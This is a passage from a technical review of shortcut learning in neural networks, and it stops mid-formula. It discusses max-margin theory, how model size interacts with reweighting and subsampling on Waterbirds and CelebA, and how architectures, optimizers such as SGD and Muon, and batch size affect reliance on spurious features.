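To test the geometric account, Nagarajan and colleagues divided MNIST into the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They passed each image through 50,000 random ReLU units, which made the classes linearly separable, and appended one spurious number. They completely reversed the correlation between this number and the label in the test data. As they raised the number's agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%, the maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily. The same happened with two classes of CIFAR-10. Unfinished training cannot explain the decline, because they examined the maximum-margin classifier itself.

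The evidence for networks is less direct. Nagarajan and colleagues drew colored lines on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a pattern that matched the class in half of the training images. A ResNet's accuracy fell by more than 10% when this correlation broke. They attribute the drop to geometric skew because the network's weights had to move farther from their starting values to fit more images. Gradient starvation or a difference in availability could also cause such a drop.

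A more careful experiment isolated statistical skew by comparing two training sets. The first contained two copies of every image, with the spurious feature agreeing with the label in one copy and disagreeing in the other. The second repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an example adds no new constraint, so the maximum-margin classifier is the same for both sets. Yet a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 were both less robust to changes in the spurious feature's size and correlation after training on the second set. If the linear theory carries over to these networks, the difference comes from the imbalance and from stopping training after a finite time.

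Nagarajan and colleagues produced a shortcut without any visible correlation by tinting photographs of cats and dogs regardless of the animal. All but about 20 of the 18,000 training images were bluish. On greenish test images, a ResNet's accuracy fell by more than 20%. Their explanation is that subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a copy of the picture in a bluish image and a negative in a greenish one. A classifier that uses this difference is right on nearly all the training images but tends to be wrong on greenish ones. The accuracy drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

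### When the shortcut outweighs the core feature

A classifier can give a spurious feature some weight and still be right on every test example. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, therefore asked when the shortcut contributes more than a core feature that always determines the label. Their inputs have $d$ coordinates:

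$$x = (Bz,\ y,\ \delta), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0, I_{d-2}).$$

The core feature is $y$ itself, and $\delta$ is noise. The shortcut $z$ agrees with $y$ in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The factor $B$ amplifies the shortcut, much like the amplification in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

With $B=10$ and $d=300$, Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It classified all of them correctly, with a final training loss of about $10^{-9}$, but after 50,000 passes through the data its test accuracy was still below 40%, worse than the 50% expected by chance. It was right on about 90% of the test examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the exceptions. Since the noise is normally distributed, these figures imply that the shortcut contributed about 2.4 times as much to the logit as the core feature did.

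The arithmetic resembles that of the geometric skew, except that noise takes over the job of fitting the exceptions. A margin of 1 costs a squared weight of 1 with the core feature, but only $1/B^2$ with the shortcut. In many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal and have a squared length of about $d$. The classifier can thus memorize an exception, giving it a margin of $m$ from noise alone, at a cost of about $m^2/d$. Suppose the core feature contributes $a$ to each majority margin and the shortcut contributes $1-a$. Each of the $k$ exceptions then needs another $2(1-a)$ from the noise, and the total squared size is about

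$$a^2 + q\,(1-a)^2, \qquad q = \frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

The minimum is at $a = q/(1+q)$, so the shortcut outweighs the core feature when $q$ is less than 1. This happens only if the shortcut is strongly amplified and there are more than about four noise dimensions per exception.

Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature to the maximum-margin classifier, with probability at least $1-\frac{1}{3n}$, if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of a large enough training set, $d \ge C_1 k\log(3n)$, and $B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$. The classifier's average margin on new exceptions is then negative, so it classifies at most half of them correctly. As a corollary, they show that this can happen with fewer weights than training examples, so overparameterization is not necessary.

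However, the theorem's constants are too large for it to cover the experiment, which had about 100 exceptions and 300 dimensions. With the values used in the proof, $C_1$ is about 5.6 million, so a case with fewer weights than examples would need more than 100 million training examples for every exception. The proof does not optimize these constants, and the effect may well occur far outside the range the theorem covers.

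The rough calculation does not predict the experiment's outcome either. With these numbers $q$ is about 1.34, so the maximum-margin classifier would get slightly more from the core feature (0.57) than from the shortcut (0.43). The calculation ignores how memorizing the exceptions affects the other 900 examples, but including this effect would increase the weight norm needed to use the noise. Puli and colleagues attribute the poor test accuracy to the maximum-margin bias. By this estimate, it is at least as plausible that training stopped before convergence, since the amplified shortcut grows much faster than the core feature early in training and the shortcut's influence would then fade slowly.

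Puli and colleagues point out that a linear classifier using only the core feature gives every example the same margin, and that it is the only linear classifier to do so when there are fewer weights than examples. The maximum-margin rule constrains only the smallest margin. Other margins can be larger, so the classifier can still use the shortcut. Puli and colleagues' margin-control losses penalize these larger margins.

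### Large margins and small ones

Puli and colleagues fault training for seeking a large margin. Shah and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since they fault networks for relying on the linear coordinate alone, which leaves a much smaller margin than using many slabs would.

Puli and colleagues assume a linear model, separable data, a loss such as cross-entropy, and training that has come close to its limit. In this setting, both features require only one threshold, and the model relies on the shortcut because of its scale rather than its simplicity. Shah and colleagues instead assume a nonlinear network and features that differ in how many linear pieces they require. Their theorem uses the hinge loss and applies to a network after relatively few training steps.

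The word "margin" can also refer to a quantity defined by the size of the weights or to the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. In a linear model, small weights and large distances go together, but a nonlinear network can fit the data with small weights and still have a boundary close to the examples. Soudry and colleagues note that it is generally unclear how a preference for small weights translates into a preference among the functions a nonlinear network computes. In the theorem by Morwani and colleagues, for example, the maximum-margin solution in terms of the weights ignores the slabs, so small weights can produce the small distances that Shah and colleagues observed.

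Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why networks fail to learn the better feature later. Morwani and colleagues' result answers this objection only when the simple feature is always right, and in Waterbirds the background is sometimes wrong. The maximum-margin account gives a reason, which the four-point example does not, why networks would still keep relying on the background. Fitting the exceptions separately can take smaller weights than learning a rule that works for every bird.

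## Model size: why overparameterized models can rely more on spurious attributes

A model needs spare parameters to memorize the exceptions to a shortcut, and small models lack them. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether enlarging a model raises its error on minority groups even as its average error falls.

### Reweighted models of different sizes

Their main experiments use reweighted training, a standard remedy for unbalanced groups. If a group $g$ makes up a share $\hat p_g$ of the training set, each of its examples counts $1/\hat p_g$ times in the loss:

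$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell_i.$$

The four groups then contribute equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. The method requires group labels during training but not afterward.

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-10, a ten-layer convolutional network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, multiplied the result by a random matrix and set negative values to zero. This gave between 1 and 10,000 random features per image. They then fitted a logistic regression to these features without a weight penalty.

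| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model with the lowest worst-group test error | width 1 | 90 random features |
| Its worst-group training error | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Its worst-group test error | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst-group test error of models with zero training error | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Worst-group test error without reweighting | over 50% at every size | about 44% |

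Average test error fell as the models grew, so choosing a model by average error alone would have favored the largest one. The large models correctly classified every training image from the smallest groups (blond men and waterbirds on land), but had their highest test error on those groups.

In the last row of the table, a large reweighted model does about as badly on the worst group as a model trained without reweighting. Increasing model size therefore removes the benefit that reweighting gives small models in these experiments, rather than causing the poor worst-group performance.

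The small models also show that the images contain patterns that predict the label in all four groups. A large model could in principle learn those patterns and memorize only the images whose labels they don't predict.

### A simulation with two controls

Sagawa and colleagues looked for the cause in synthetic data. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, each either +1 or −1, and an input of 200 numbers. The first 100 numbers equal $y$ plus noise with a variance of 100, and the other 100 equal $a$ plus noise with a variance of 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. The model is again a reweighted logistic regression on random features.

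The lowest worst-group test error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit the training set. In much larger models, the error leveled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious signal with pure noise, a large model performed best, so the spurious feature causes the higher error in large models.

They then varied the majority fraction, which is the share of examples in which $a$ agrees with $y$, and the spurious-core information ratio, which is the noise variance of the core numbers divided by that of the spurious numbers. When this ratio is high, $a$ is easier to infer from the spurious numbers than $y$ is from the core numbers. Larger models did worse on the minority only when both the majority fraction and the ratio were high. With a majority fraction of 50%, the large models did better than all the small ones.

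A high information ratio is a strong assumption. Averaging the 100 core numbers leaves noise with a variance of 1, so a classifier that uses only the core feature is wrong 15.9% of the time. The spurious feature is wrong only on the minority examples, which make up 10% of the data. The shortcut in this simulation is therefore more predictive than the core feature, whereas in Waterbirds the bird determines the label. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts need not be less noisy than core features, and suggest that an accurate but complex core feature could have the same effect. The simulation matches Waterbirds only if we treat whatever a model fails to learn about birds as noise.

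### Counting the examples to memorize

To explain the result mathematically, Sagawa and colleagues use a linear model in which memorization has an exact meaning. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma^2$. The model's weights on the noise are a sum of these vectors,

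$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,x_{\text{noise},i},$$

and a large $\alpha_i$ changes the prediction for example $i$ while leaving all other predictions almost unchanged. The model memorizes an example if $|\alpha_i|$ exceeds a fixed threshold.

As in Puli and colleagues' example, memorizing requires larger weights. Here, memorizing an example with margin $m$ adds $m^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared norm of the weights, so the maximum-margin classifier tends to memorize few examples. A separating classifier that uses only the spurious feature has to memorize the minority examples, while one that uses only the core feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all examples because that feature is noisy.

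In a training set of 3,000 examples, suppose the core feature has a noise variance of 1 and the spurious feature has almost no noise. A model that uses only the core feature misclassifies about 476 examples, which it must memorize to fit the training set. A model that uses only the spurious feature must instead memorize the minority examples, where that feature disagrees with the label. Using the spurious feature therefore requires less memorization if there are 300 minority examples, but more if there are 600.

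This count is rough because every example needs a margin of at least 1, so the classifier must also use the noise to reach that margin on some correctly classified examples. A classifier can also combine the two features. The next table accounts for both points. It assumes perpendicular noise vectors of length one and omits the weights on the two features, which would add less than 1 to the totals.

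| Minority examples | Squared weights, core only | Squared weights, shortcut only | Squared weights, best combination | Minority test error of the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,390 | 1,080 | 670 | 58% |
| 600 | 1,390 | 1,920 | 1,020 | 39% |
| 1,500 | 1,390 | 3,000 | 1,390 | 16% |

The 58% error is close to the 55% at which the simulation levels off. The table also shows that the change is gradual. With 600 minority examples, using the shortcut alone takes larger weights than using the core feature alone, but the best combination still relies on the shortcut enough to more than double the minority error.

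Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers a much more extreme case. It states that, with enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group. Without noise features and with unlimited data, reweighted training brings the worst-group error below one quarter. The proof first shows that the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights, memorizes at most one majority example in 200. A classifier that ignored the spurious feature would have to memorize far more, so the maximum-margin classifier must use that feature.

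The theorem applies only when there are at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, or more than 200,000 examples in all. In CelebA, one training image in 117 shows a blond man, and in Waterbirds, one in 20 belongs to a minority group. The theorem therefore applies to none of the experiments, although the calculation above suggests that the effect can occur with less extreme numbers.

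### Why reweighting fails and discarding data works

Giving a group more weight is like repeating its examples, which adds no new constraint on the margins. When the data are separable, reweighted and ordinary training therefore approach the same maximum-margin classifier.

The loss function shows how this happens. For large margins, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by $c$ gives

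$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log c)}.$$

A weight of $c$ therefore has the same effect as requiring a margin larger by $\log c$. In CelebA, a blond man gets about 52 times the weight of a non-blond woman, which is equivalent to an extra margin of about 4. The extra margin matters while margins are small but becomes negligible as they grow without limit. In a model too small to separate the data, the margins stay bounded, so the weights keep their effect.

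Removing examples changes the solution. Sagawa and colleagues kept all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each other group. This left 3.4% of CelebA, or about 5,500 images. A large network trained on them had an average test error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted small network, which used all the data, had a similar average error (11.3%) but a worst-group error of 25.6%. On subsampled data, larger models did better on average and in the worst group.

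Subsampling works because it removes the examples that made the shortcut useful. In the case with 3,000 examples, 300 of them in the minority, it leaves 600. The shortcut misclassifies the 300 minority examples, while the core feature misclassifies only about 95 of the 600. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) identifies another advantage of equal groups. Larger groups tend to contain more extreme examples, and in its proof, the threshold that governs the spurious weight depends on the difference between the extremes expected in the two groups. This difference disappears when the groups are the same size.

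Subsampling also raises the average error, which was 4.6% with ordinary training on all of CelebA. It can also remove the wrong examples if it balances only the classes. In Waterbirds, reducing the landbirds to the number of waterbirds cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that this lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but raised it on CelebA, because there it keeps every blond man.

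A strong weight penalty can also help because it stops the model from fitting every example, so the group weights again affect what it learns. As in the 2019 experiments, a strong penalty lowered worst-group error in large models only when training also took the groups into account. On CelebA, however, the best reweighted model was still small.

Theoretical results suggest that a regularization penalty alone may do little to reduce reliance on spurious attributes. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that the penalty that minimizes ordinary test loss in linear regression lies in a range where increasing the penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation. They extend the analysis to random-feature models by showing that an overparameterized random-feature model is equivalent to a regularized linear regression.

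### Other ways to fit every example

Perhaps the fault lies with the maximum margin, and a better training rule could fit every example without using the shortcut. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no such rule exists. Their inputs follow the distribution

$$x \mid y \;\sim\; \mathcal N\big(y\mu_c + y\,\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are perpendicular core and spurious directions. The number $\theta$ gives the strength and sign of the spurious correlation in one environment, such as one hospital's X-rays. The training data come from two environments with known membership and different values of $\theta$. A classifier's robust error is its highest error for any $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

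For suitable parameters, any linear classifier that separates the training data by more than a chosen margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 50% with 99% probability. One classifier with a robust error close to zero also separates the data, but no method can reliably distinguish it from the other separating classifiers using the data.

The reason is easiest to see when $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. With far more dimensions than examples, the useful part of any learned classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples, $\sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. Each example from the first environment contributes some of $\mu_s$, and these contributions cancel only if the weights $\beta_i$ in that environment sum to about zero. But each example is mostly noise, so its margin depends largely on its own weight. The weights in the first environment must therefore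 have a positive sum for the classifier to get all of its examples right, and this gives the classifier a component along the spurious direction $\mu_s$.

A method that does not have to fit every example can avoid this. Wald and colleagues use half of the data to build one classifier per environment by averaging the products $y_i x_i$. They use the other half only to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, which are too few parameters to memorize the examples. The weights must give positive examples from both environments the same average score. When $\theta$ is 1 and 0 in the two environments, the first classifier gets almost no weight.

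In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, five existing methods for learning invariant classifiers beat ordinary training in low dimensions. In high dimensions, all five fitted every training example and lost their advantage. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues added a penalty on the difference in false negative rates between backgrounds. The penalty reduced the difference only until the model had about 1,000 random features and began to fit every training image. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

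The theorem is consistent with the success of subsampling, because a model trained on a balanced subset fits every example it sees but does not have to fit the ones that Sagawa and colleagues discarded. The theorem applies only to linear classifiers and requires the number of dimensions to be at least on the order of the square of the number of examples. It also requires the spurious signal to be stronger than the core signal, unless the second environment is very small or the margin is large.

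### Ordinary training and pretrained models

Many developers do not know the groups in their data, so they cannot reweight them. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) therefore varied model size under ordinary training, without reweighting. They used several families of image networks and the language model BERT, changed depth and width separately, and trained each model until it fit nearly all of the training data. Larger models never did noticeably worse than smaller ones on the worst group.

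Models trained from random weights performed about equally badly at every size. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds, where going from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%. They also improved with size on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the spurious feature. Size made no clear difference on CelebA.

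These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found high worst-group error at every model size without reweighting. Larger pretrained models may do better because they usually have better features from pretraining, rather than because of size itself. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the features for recognizing birds in Waterbirds came largely from pretraining. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size, which also supports this explanation.

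Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyze a case in which overparameterization does not hurt the minority group. They derive the limiting minority error of a random-feature regression, and plots of their formulas show it falling or staying level as the number of features grows beyond the number of examples. However, their model contains no shortcut. Both groups have the same distribution of inputs but follow different linear rules, so no single function can be right for both, whereas in Waterbirds one rule about birds is right for every group. Maity and colleagues also found that adding parameters could hurt the minority in other models, namely in linear regression, and in random-feature classification when the two groups' rules pointed in sufficiently different directions.

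LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes, which does not require labels for the spurious attribute. They fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and did not stop training early. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 12 points among models that fit every training example and by up to 40 points among those that did not. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not, it instead fell slightly once the models were large enough to fit every training example. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse.

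The unsuitable methods included reweighting the smaller class and sampling it more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, both raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but the gain disappeared as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because the models repeatedly see the same minority examples from the smaller class. Maximum-margin theory also predicts this decline, since reweighting has less effect as the margins grow.

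| Training method | Models | Worst-group error as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted by group (Sagawa and colleagues) | ResNet-10, random features | rises once models fit every example |
| Subsampled by group (Sagawa and colleagues) | ResNet-10, random features | falls |
| Ordinary (Pham and colleagues) | trained from random weights | stays high |
| Ordinary (Pham and colleagues) | pretrained | falls on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, level on CelebA |
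| Suitable class balancing (LaBonte and colleagues) | pretrained | mostly falls |

The 2020 result came from reweighted training, although LaBonte and colleagues describe it as coming from ordinary training on unbalanced data, which would make it contradict Pham and colleagues. The difference in training explains most of the apparent disagreement. Increasing model size does the most harm when a small model has low worst-group error only because it cannot fit every reweighted example. Under ordinary training, the small model already does poorly on the minority, so a larger one cannot do much worse. When the training set itself is balanced, using the shortcut no longer greatly reduces the number of examples the model must memorize, and extra parameters can improve worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy.

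### Models used without further training

Models such as CLIP, which learn from images and their captions, can classify pictures without training on the task. They compare an image with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and choose the closest. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides ImageNet and CelebA, they used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country cars in which the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are spurious features.

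The rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet. For worst-group accuracy, it was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars, which is indistinguishable from zero. Larger models are often trained on different data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average across these 26 comparisons, the larger model's accuracy was 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

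Larger models did worse on UrbanCars on average, but not consistently. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the lower average comes from a few large drops. The comparisons are also not independent, because they come from only 11 sets of related models.

The models never trained on the labeled images from CelebA or UrbanCars, so memorizing exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues describe it, cannot directly explain these results. Any shortcut the models use must come from the captioned images they trained on. In the same study, the size of that training set predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (rank correlation 0.41) better than the number of parameters did.

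## Comparisons of architectures, optimizers and amounts of data

A network's preference for simple features could come from its architecture, its optimizer, or a training set too small to justify more complex features. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one at a time.

### Networks before training

Training changes a network's parameters, but its predictions depend only on the function those parameters compute. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from each setting of the parameters to the function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. If simple functions have the most, a network with random parameters will usually compute a simple function even before training.

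A single unit with two inputs, each +1 or −1, is enough to show the effect. The unit outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, with all three parameters drawn from the same normal distribution. There are 16 ways to assign an output to the four possible input pairs, and the geometry of the parameter space determines their probabilities.

| Function | Number of functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
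| Constant | 2 | 10.8% |
| Copies or negates one input | 4 | 10.8% |
| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | 4.4% |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0% |

Of the 16 functions, those that depend on at most one input are each about 2.5 times as likely as those of the AND or OR type, and a single unit cannot compute XOR. A uniform choice would give each function a probability of 6.25%.

For large networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues rely on a result from algorithmic information theory. If a map is simple to describe and produces some outputs more often than others, the probability of an output has an upper bound that falls exponentially with the length of its shortest description. The result does not prove that a given map has this bias, so researchers still have to sample networks to check for it. Because the result gives only an upper bound, a particular simple function can still be rare.

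Teney and colleagues measured simplicity by frequency in *Neural Redshift* (2024), and Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, adopted their test. They give a network with two inputs and one output random weights, compute its output at 90,000 points on a grid, and treat the result as a grayscale picture. A Fourier transform then splits the picture into waves. If $\tilde f(k)$ is the size of the wave with frequency $k$, the network's complexity is the average frequency,

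$$c(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)},$$

and its simplicity score is the average of $1/c(f)$ over 100 random draws of the weights. A picture with three quarters of its weight at frequency 1 and one quarter at frequency 9 has a complexity of 3.

Two common components, residual connections and layer normalization, raised the score. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the input can pass through unchanged. Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread. SimBa combines both components with an initial step that standardizes each input. Lee and colleagues designed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a high total reward, called the return.

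On tasks with simulated humanoids, a standard fully connected network did worse as Lee and colleagues enlarged it from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, while SimBa kept improving. On hard tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, residual connections raised the standard network's average return by 50 points, layer normalization by 150, and all of SimBa's components together by 550. Among four architectures, those with higher simplicity scores benefited more from added parameters.

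These results are correlations, and the components do more than make an untrained network's output smoother. Standardized inputs and layer normalization also keep activations at a stable size, which matters in reinforcement learning because the data change as the agent learns. Either effect could explain the returns, and testing a component that raised the score without stabilizing training would separate the two. The returns also come from the environments where the agents trained, so they don't show whether a stronger simplicity bias makes an agent more likely to rely on a shortcut.

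An untrained network with random parameters almost never fits the training data, so tests of such networks do not show which of the fitting functions gradient descent will find. The tests also measure smoothness on an abstract grid, so they do not show whether a background is easier to learn than a bird. If training picked at random among the parameter settings that fit the data, the parameter-function map would be the whole explanation, and the choice of optimizer would not affect which feature a network uses.

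### SGD, Adam and Muon

The choice of optimizer does make a difference in experiments by Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon is a recent optimizer that often trains networks faster than its competitors, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. For each weight matrix, it starts from the gradient with momentum, $G$, and its singular value decomposition:

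$$G = USV^{\top}.$$

The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths of the separate directions in which the gradient would change the weights. SGD moves the weights along $G$, so it moves them furthest in the strongest direction. Muon replaces every nonzero strength with one and moves the weights along $UV^{\top}$, so it moves them the same distance in each direction.

Suppose a two-layer linear network with very small initial weights is trained with squared error on a target that has two components, with strengths 4 and 1. Gradient descent learns the strong component first, and the weak one takes about four times as long. Under Muon's rule, both grow at the same speed until each reaches its target. The time this takes is proportional to the square root of the component's strength, so Muon learns the weak component in half the time it takes to learn the strong one. Dragutinović and colleagues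 credit this analysis to Vasudeva and colleagues. It simplifies Muon by leaving out momentum and computing the decomposition exactly.

Earlier papers, including one by Vasudeva and colleagues that compared SGD with Adam, had said that if SGD learns features one at a time, it should do worse when one of them is a shortcut. To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one extra lit pixel whose position revealed the class. The digit was the core feature and the pixel was the spurious one.

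At the standard brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on test images without the pixel. On images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the network trained with SGD ended up following the digit more often than the pixel, and the one trained with Muon did the opposite. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the extra pixel.

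The linear theory suggests this happens because SGD learns the stronger feature first, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. In the bright case, Muon learns both together, so it relies at least partly on the digit. Training ten times as long did not remove SGD's preference for the digit in the faint case. Linear classifiers fitted to the last hidden layer recovered both features perfectly under either optimizer, so the network represented both features in each case, but the optimizers differed in how strongly the output depended on each feature.

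Both networks had the same architecture and initial weights drawn from the same distribution, so the parameter-function map alone cannot explain why they preferred different features.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Peak accuracy is the highest value at any checkpoint, and finding that checkpoint requires test images without the shortcut, which a developer might not have. The reported settings also include a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon but list none for SGD. In experiments by Das and colleagues, such settings accounted for most of the apparent difference between Adam and SGD. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, which is small for the convolutional layers, and small initial weights encourage learning in stages. The reversal is an experimental result for one small network and one dataset, and its explanation has been proved only for linear networks and a simplified form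 of transformer attention.

Adam resembles Muon in this theory. A common simplification of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every weight moves by the same amount. In a linear network with one weight per feature in each layer, this simplified Adam has exactly the same dynamics as the simplified Muon. The full Adam algorithm is harder to analyze, and the evidence that it performs worse than SGD when the pixel is faint comes from the experiment.

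Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2, but it could not when trained with Muon. The SGD-trained network relied mostly on one attention head, while the Muon-trained network used both heads about equally.

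That result is fragile. The transformer trained with SGD also failed on the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues used cross-entropy instead of squared error, added layer normalization, added the usual fully connected layers, or used smaller attention heads. Most language models use the first three, so although the experiment shows that SGD can find the shared rule in a favorable setting, it gives little reason to expect the same in a full-size model.

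### Full batches and mini-batches

SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples (a mini-batch), while full-batch gradient descent uses all of them. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that full batches favor shortcuts and mini-batches favor core features. They model each training example as a player in a game. A player can push the network to train either a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. In the next round, more players adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, though each player also switches by mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

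Let $w_c$ and $w_s$ be the amounts of training that the core and shortcut subnetworks have already received, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measure how much the two strategies interfere. The payoffs are then

| | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Player pushes the core | $1+\gamma w_s-w_c$ | $-\gamma(1+\gamma w_s-w_c)$ |
| Player pushes the shortcut | $\gamma(1-w_s-\gamma w_c)$ | $1-w_s-\gamma w_c$ |

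Early in training, the shortcut might have a lead, with $w_s=0.4$ and $w_c=0$. If $\gamma=0.5$, a player who pushes the core gets 1.2 if the other player does too and −0.6 if the other pushes the shortcut. A player who pushes the shortcut gets 0.3 and 0.6 in the same two cases. The best outcome for all players is that everyone pushes the core, which gives each of them 1.2 instead of 0.6. But a full-batch update averages over all players, and pushing the core gives a higher payoff only if more than 57% of them do it.

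So 57% of the players have to switch by mistake to move the population from the shortcut to the core, while 43% are enough to move it back. When mistakes are very rare, the population spends nearly all of its time at the shortcut. The theorem for full batches requires that the shortcut's lead is not too large, because its payoff shrinks as the network learns it. (The printed statement reverses the two subnetworks in this condition, but the proof has them in the right order.)

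With mini-batches, a player's payoff depends only on the other players in its batch. In batches of one, anyone who pushes the core gets 1.2, so the core strategy wins immediately. For larger batches, the proof relies on shuffles that happen to group the players who push the core. Suppose 300 of 60,000 players push the core and the batch size is 100. If a shuffle places all 300 in the same three batches, each gets 1.2, and their number grows. The number of mistakes needed to start this process does not depend on the size of the dataset, but the number needed to leave the core strategy grows with it, so the core strategy wins in a large enough dataset.

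However, the chance that a shuffle concentrates the 300 players enough to give them the higher payoff is less than one in $10^{700}$. This does not affect the theorem, which takes training time to infinity before taking $\varepsilon$ to zero. In any realistic shuffle, a batch of 100 has roughly the same composition as the whole dataset, and the payoffs are close to those for a full batch. The proof therefore does not explain why batches of ordinary size would favor core features within a real training run.

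The theorems also assume that the two subnetworks already exist and share no neurons, and that each example follows one of only two strategies. Li and colleagues offer some support for the first assumption. After training a network on colored digits, they refitted its last layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three encoded the digit and a fourth encoded the color. This shows separation in the last hidden layer but doesn't establish it for earlier layers.

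The experimental evidence for an effect of batch size is more direct. Li and colleagues trained networks on colored digits whose color matched the label 90% of the time. When color and label conflicted, networks trained with smaller batches were less likely to classify the image by color, and adding random noise to the images made this more likely. The paper also reports test accuracies of 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with full batches, but the test images had the same correlation between color and label as the training images, so this difference is weak evidence about shortcuts. Smaller batches also mean more updates in each pass through the data, which could by itself give the network more time to learn a slow feature.

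Their data also show why color has an early lead. Color accounts for 25.4% of the variance in the pixel values and the digit class for 16.6%. But the class averages also differ in color, because 90% of the images in each class have the same color. This difference alone would account for about $0.8^2 \times 25.4\% = 16.3\%$ of the variance. The shapes of the digits therefore add almost nothing to the difference between the class averages, and color's advantage over shape is much larger than the gap between 25.4% and 16.6%.

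### The cost of a complex feature in bits

In the compression account by Marty and colleagues, the amount of data can change which rule a network learns even if the architecture and optimizer stay the same. Encoding a rule $p$ and the labels of $N$ examples takes $L(p) + N\,h(p)$ bits on average, where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description and $h(p)$ is the number of bits needed to encode one label given the rule.

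Suppose a background rule is right 90% of the time and takes 100 bits to describe, while a bird rule is right 99% of the time and takes 1,000 bits. For a rule that is wrong with probability $q$, each label costs

$$h = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

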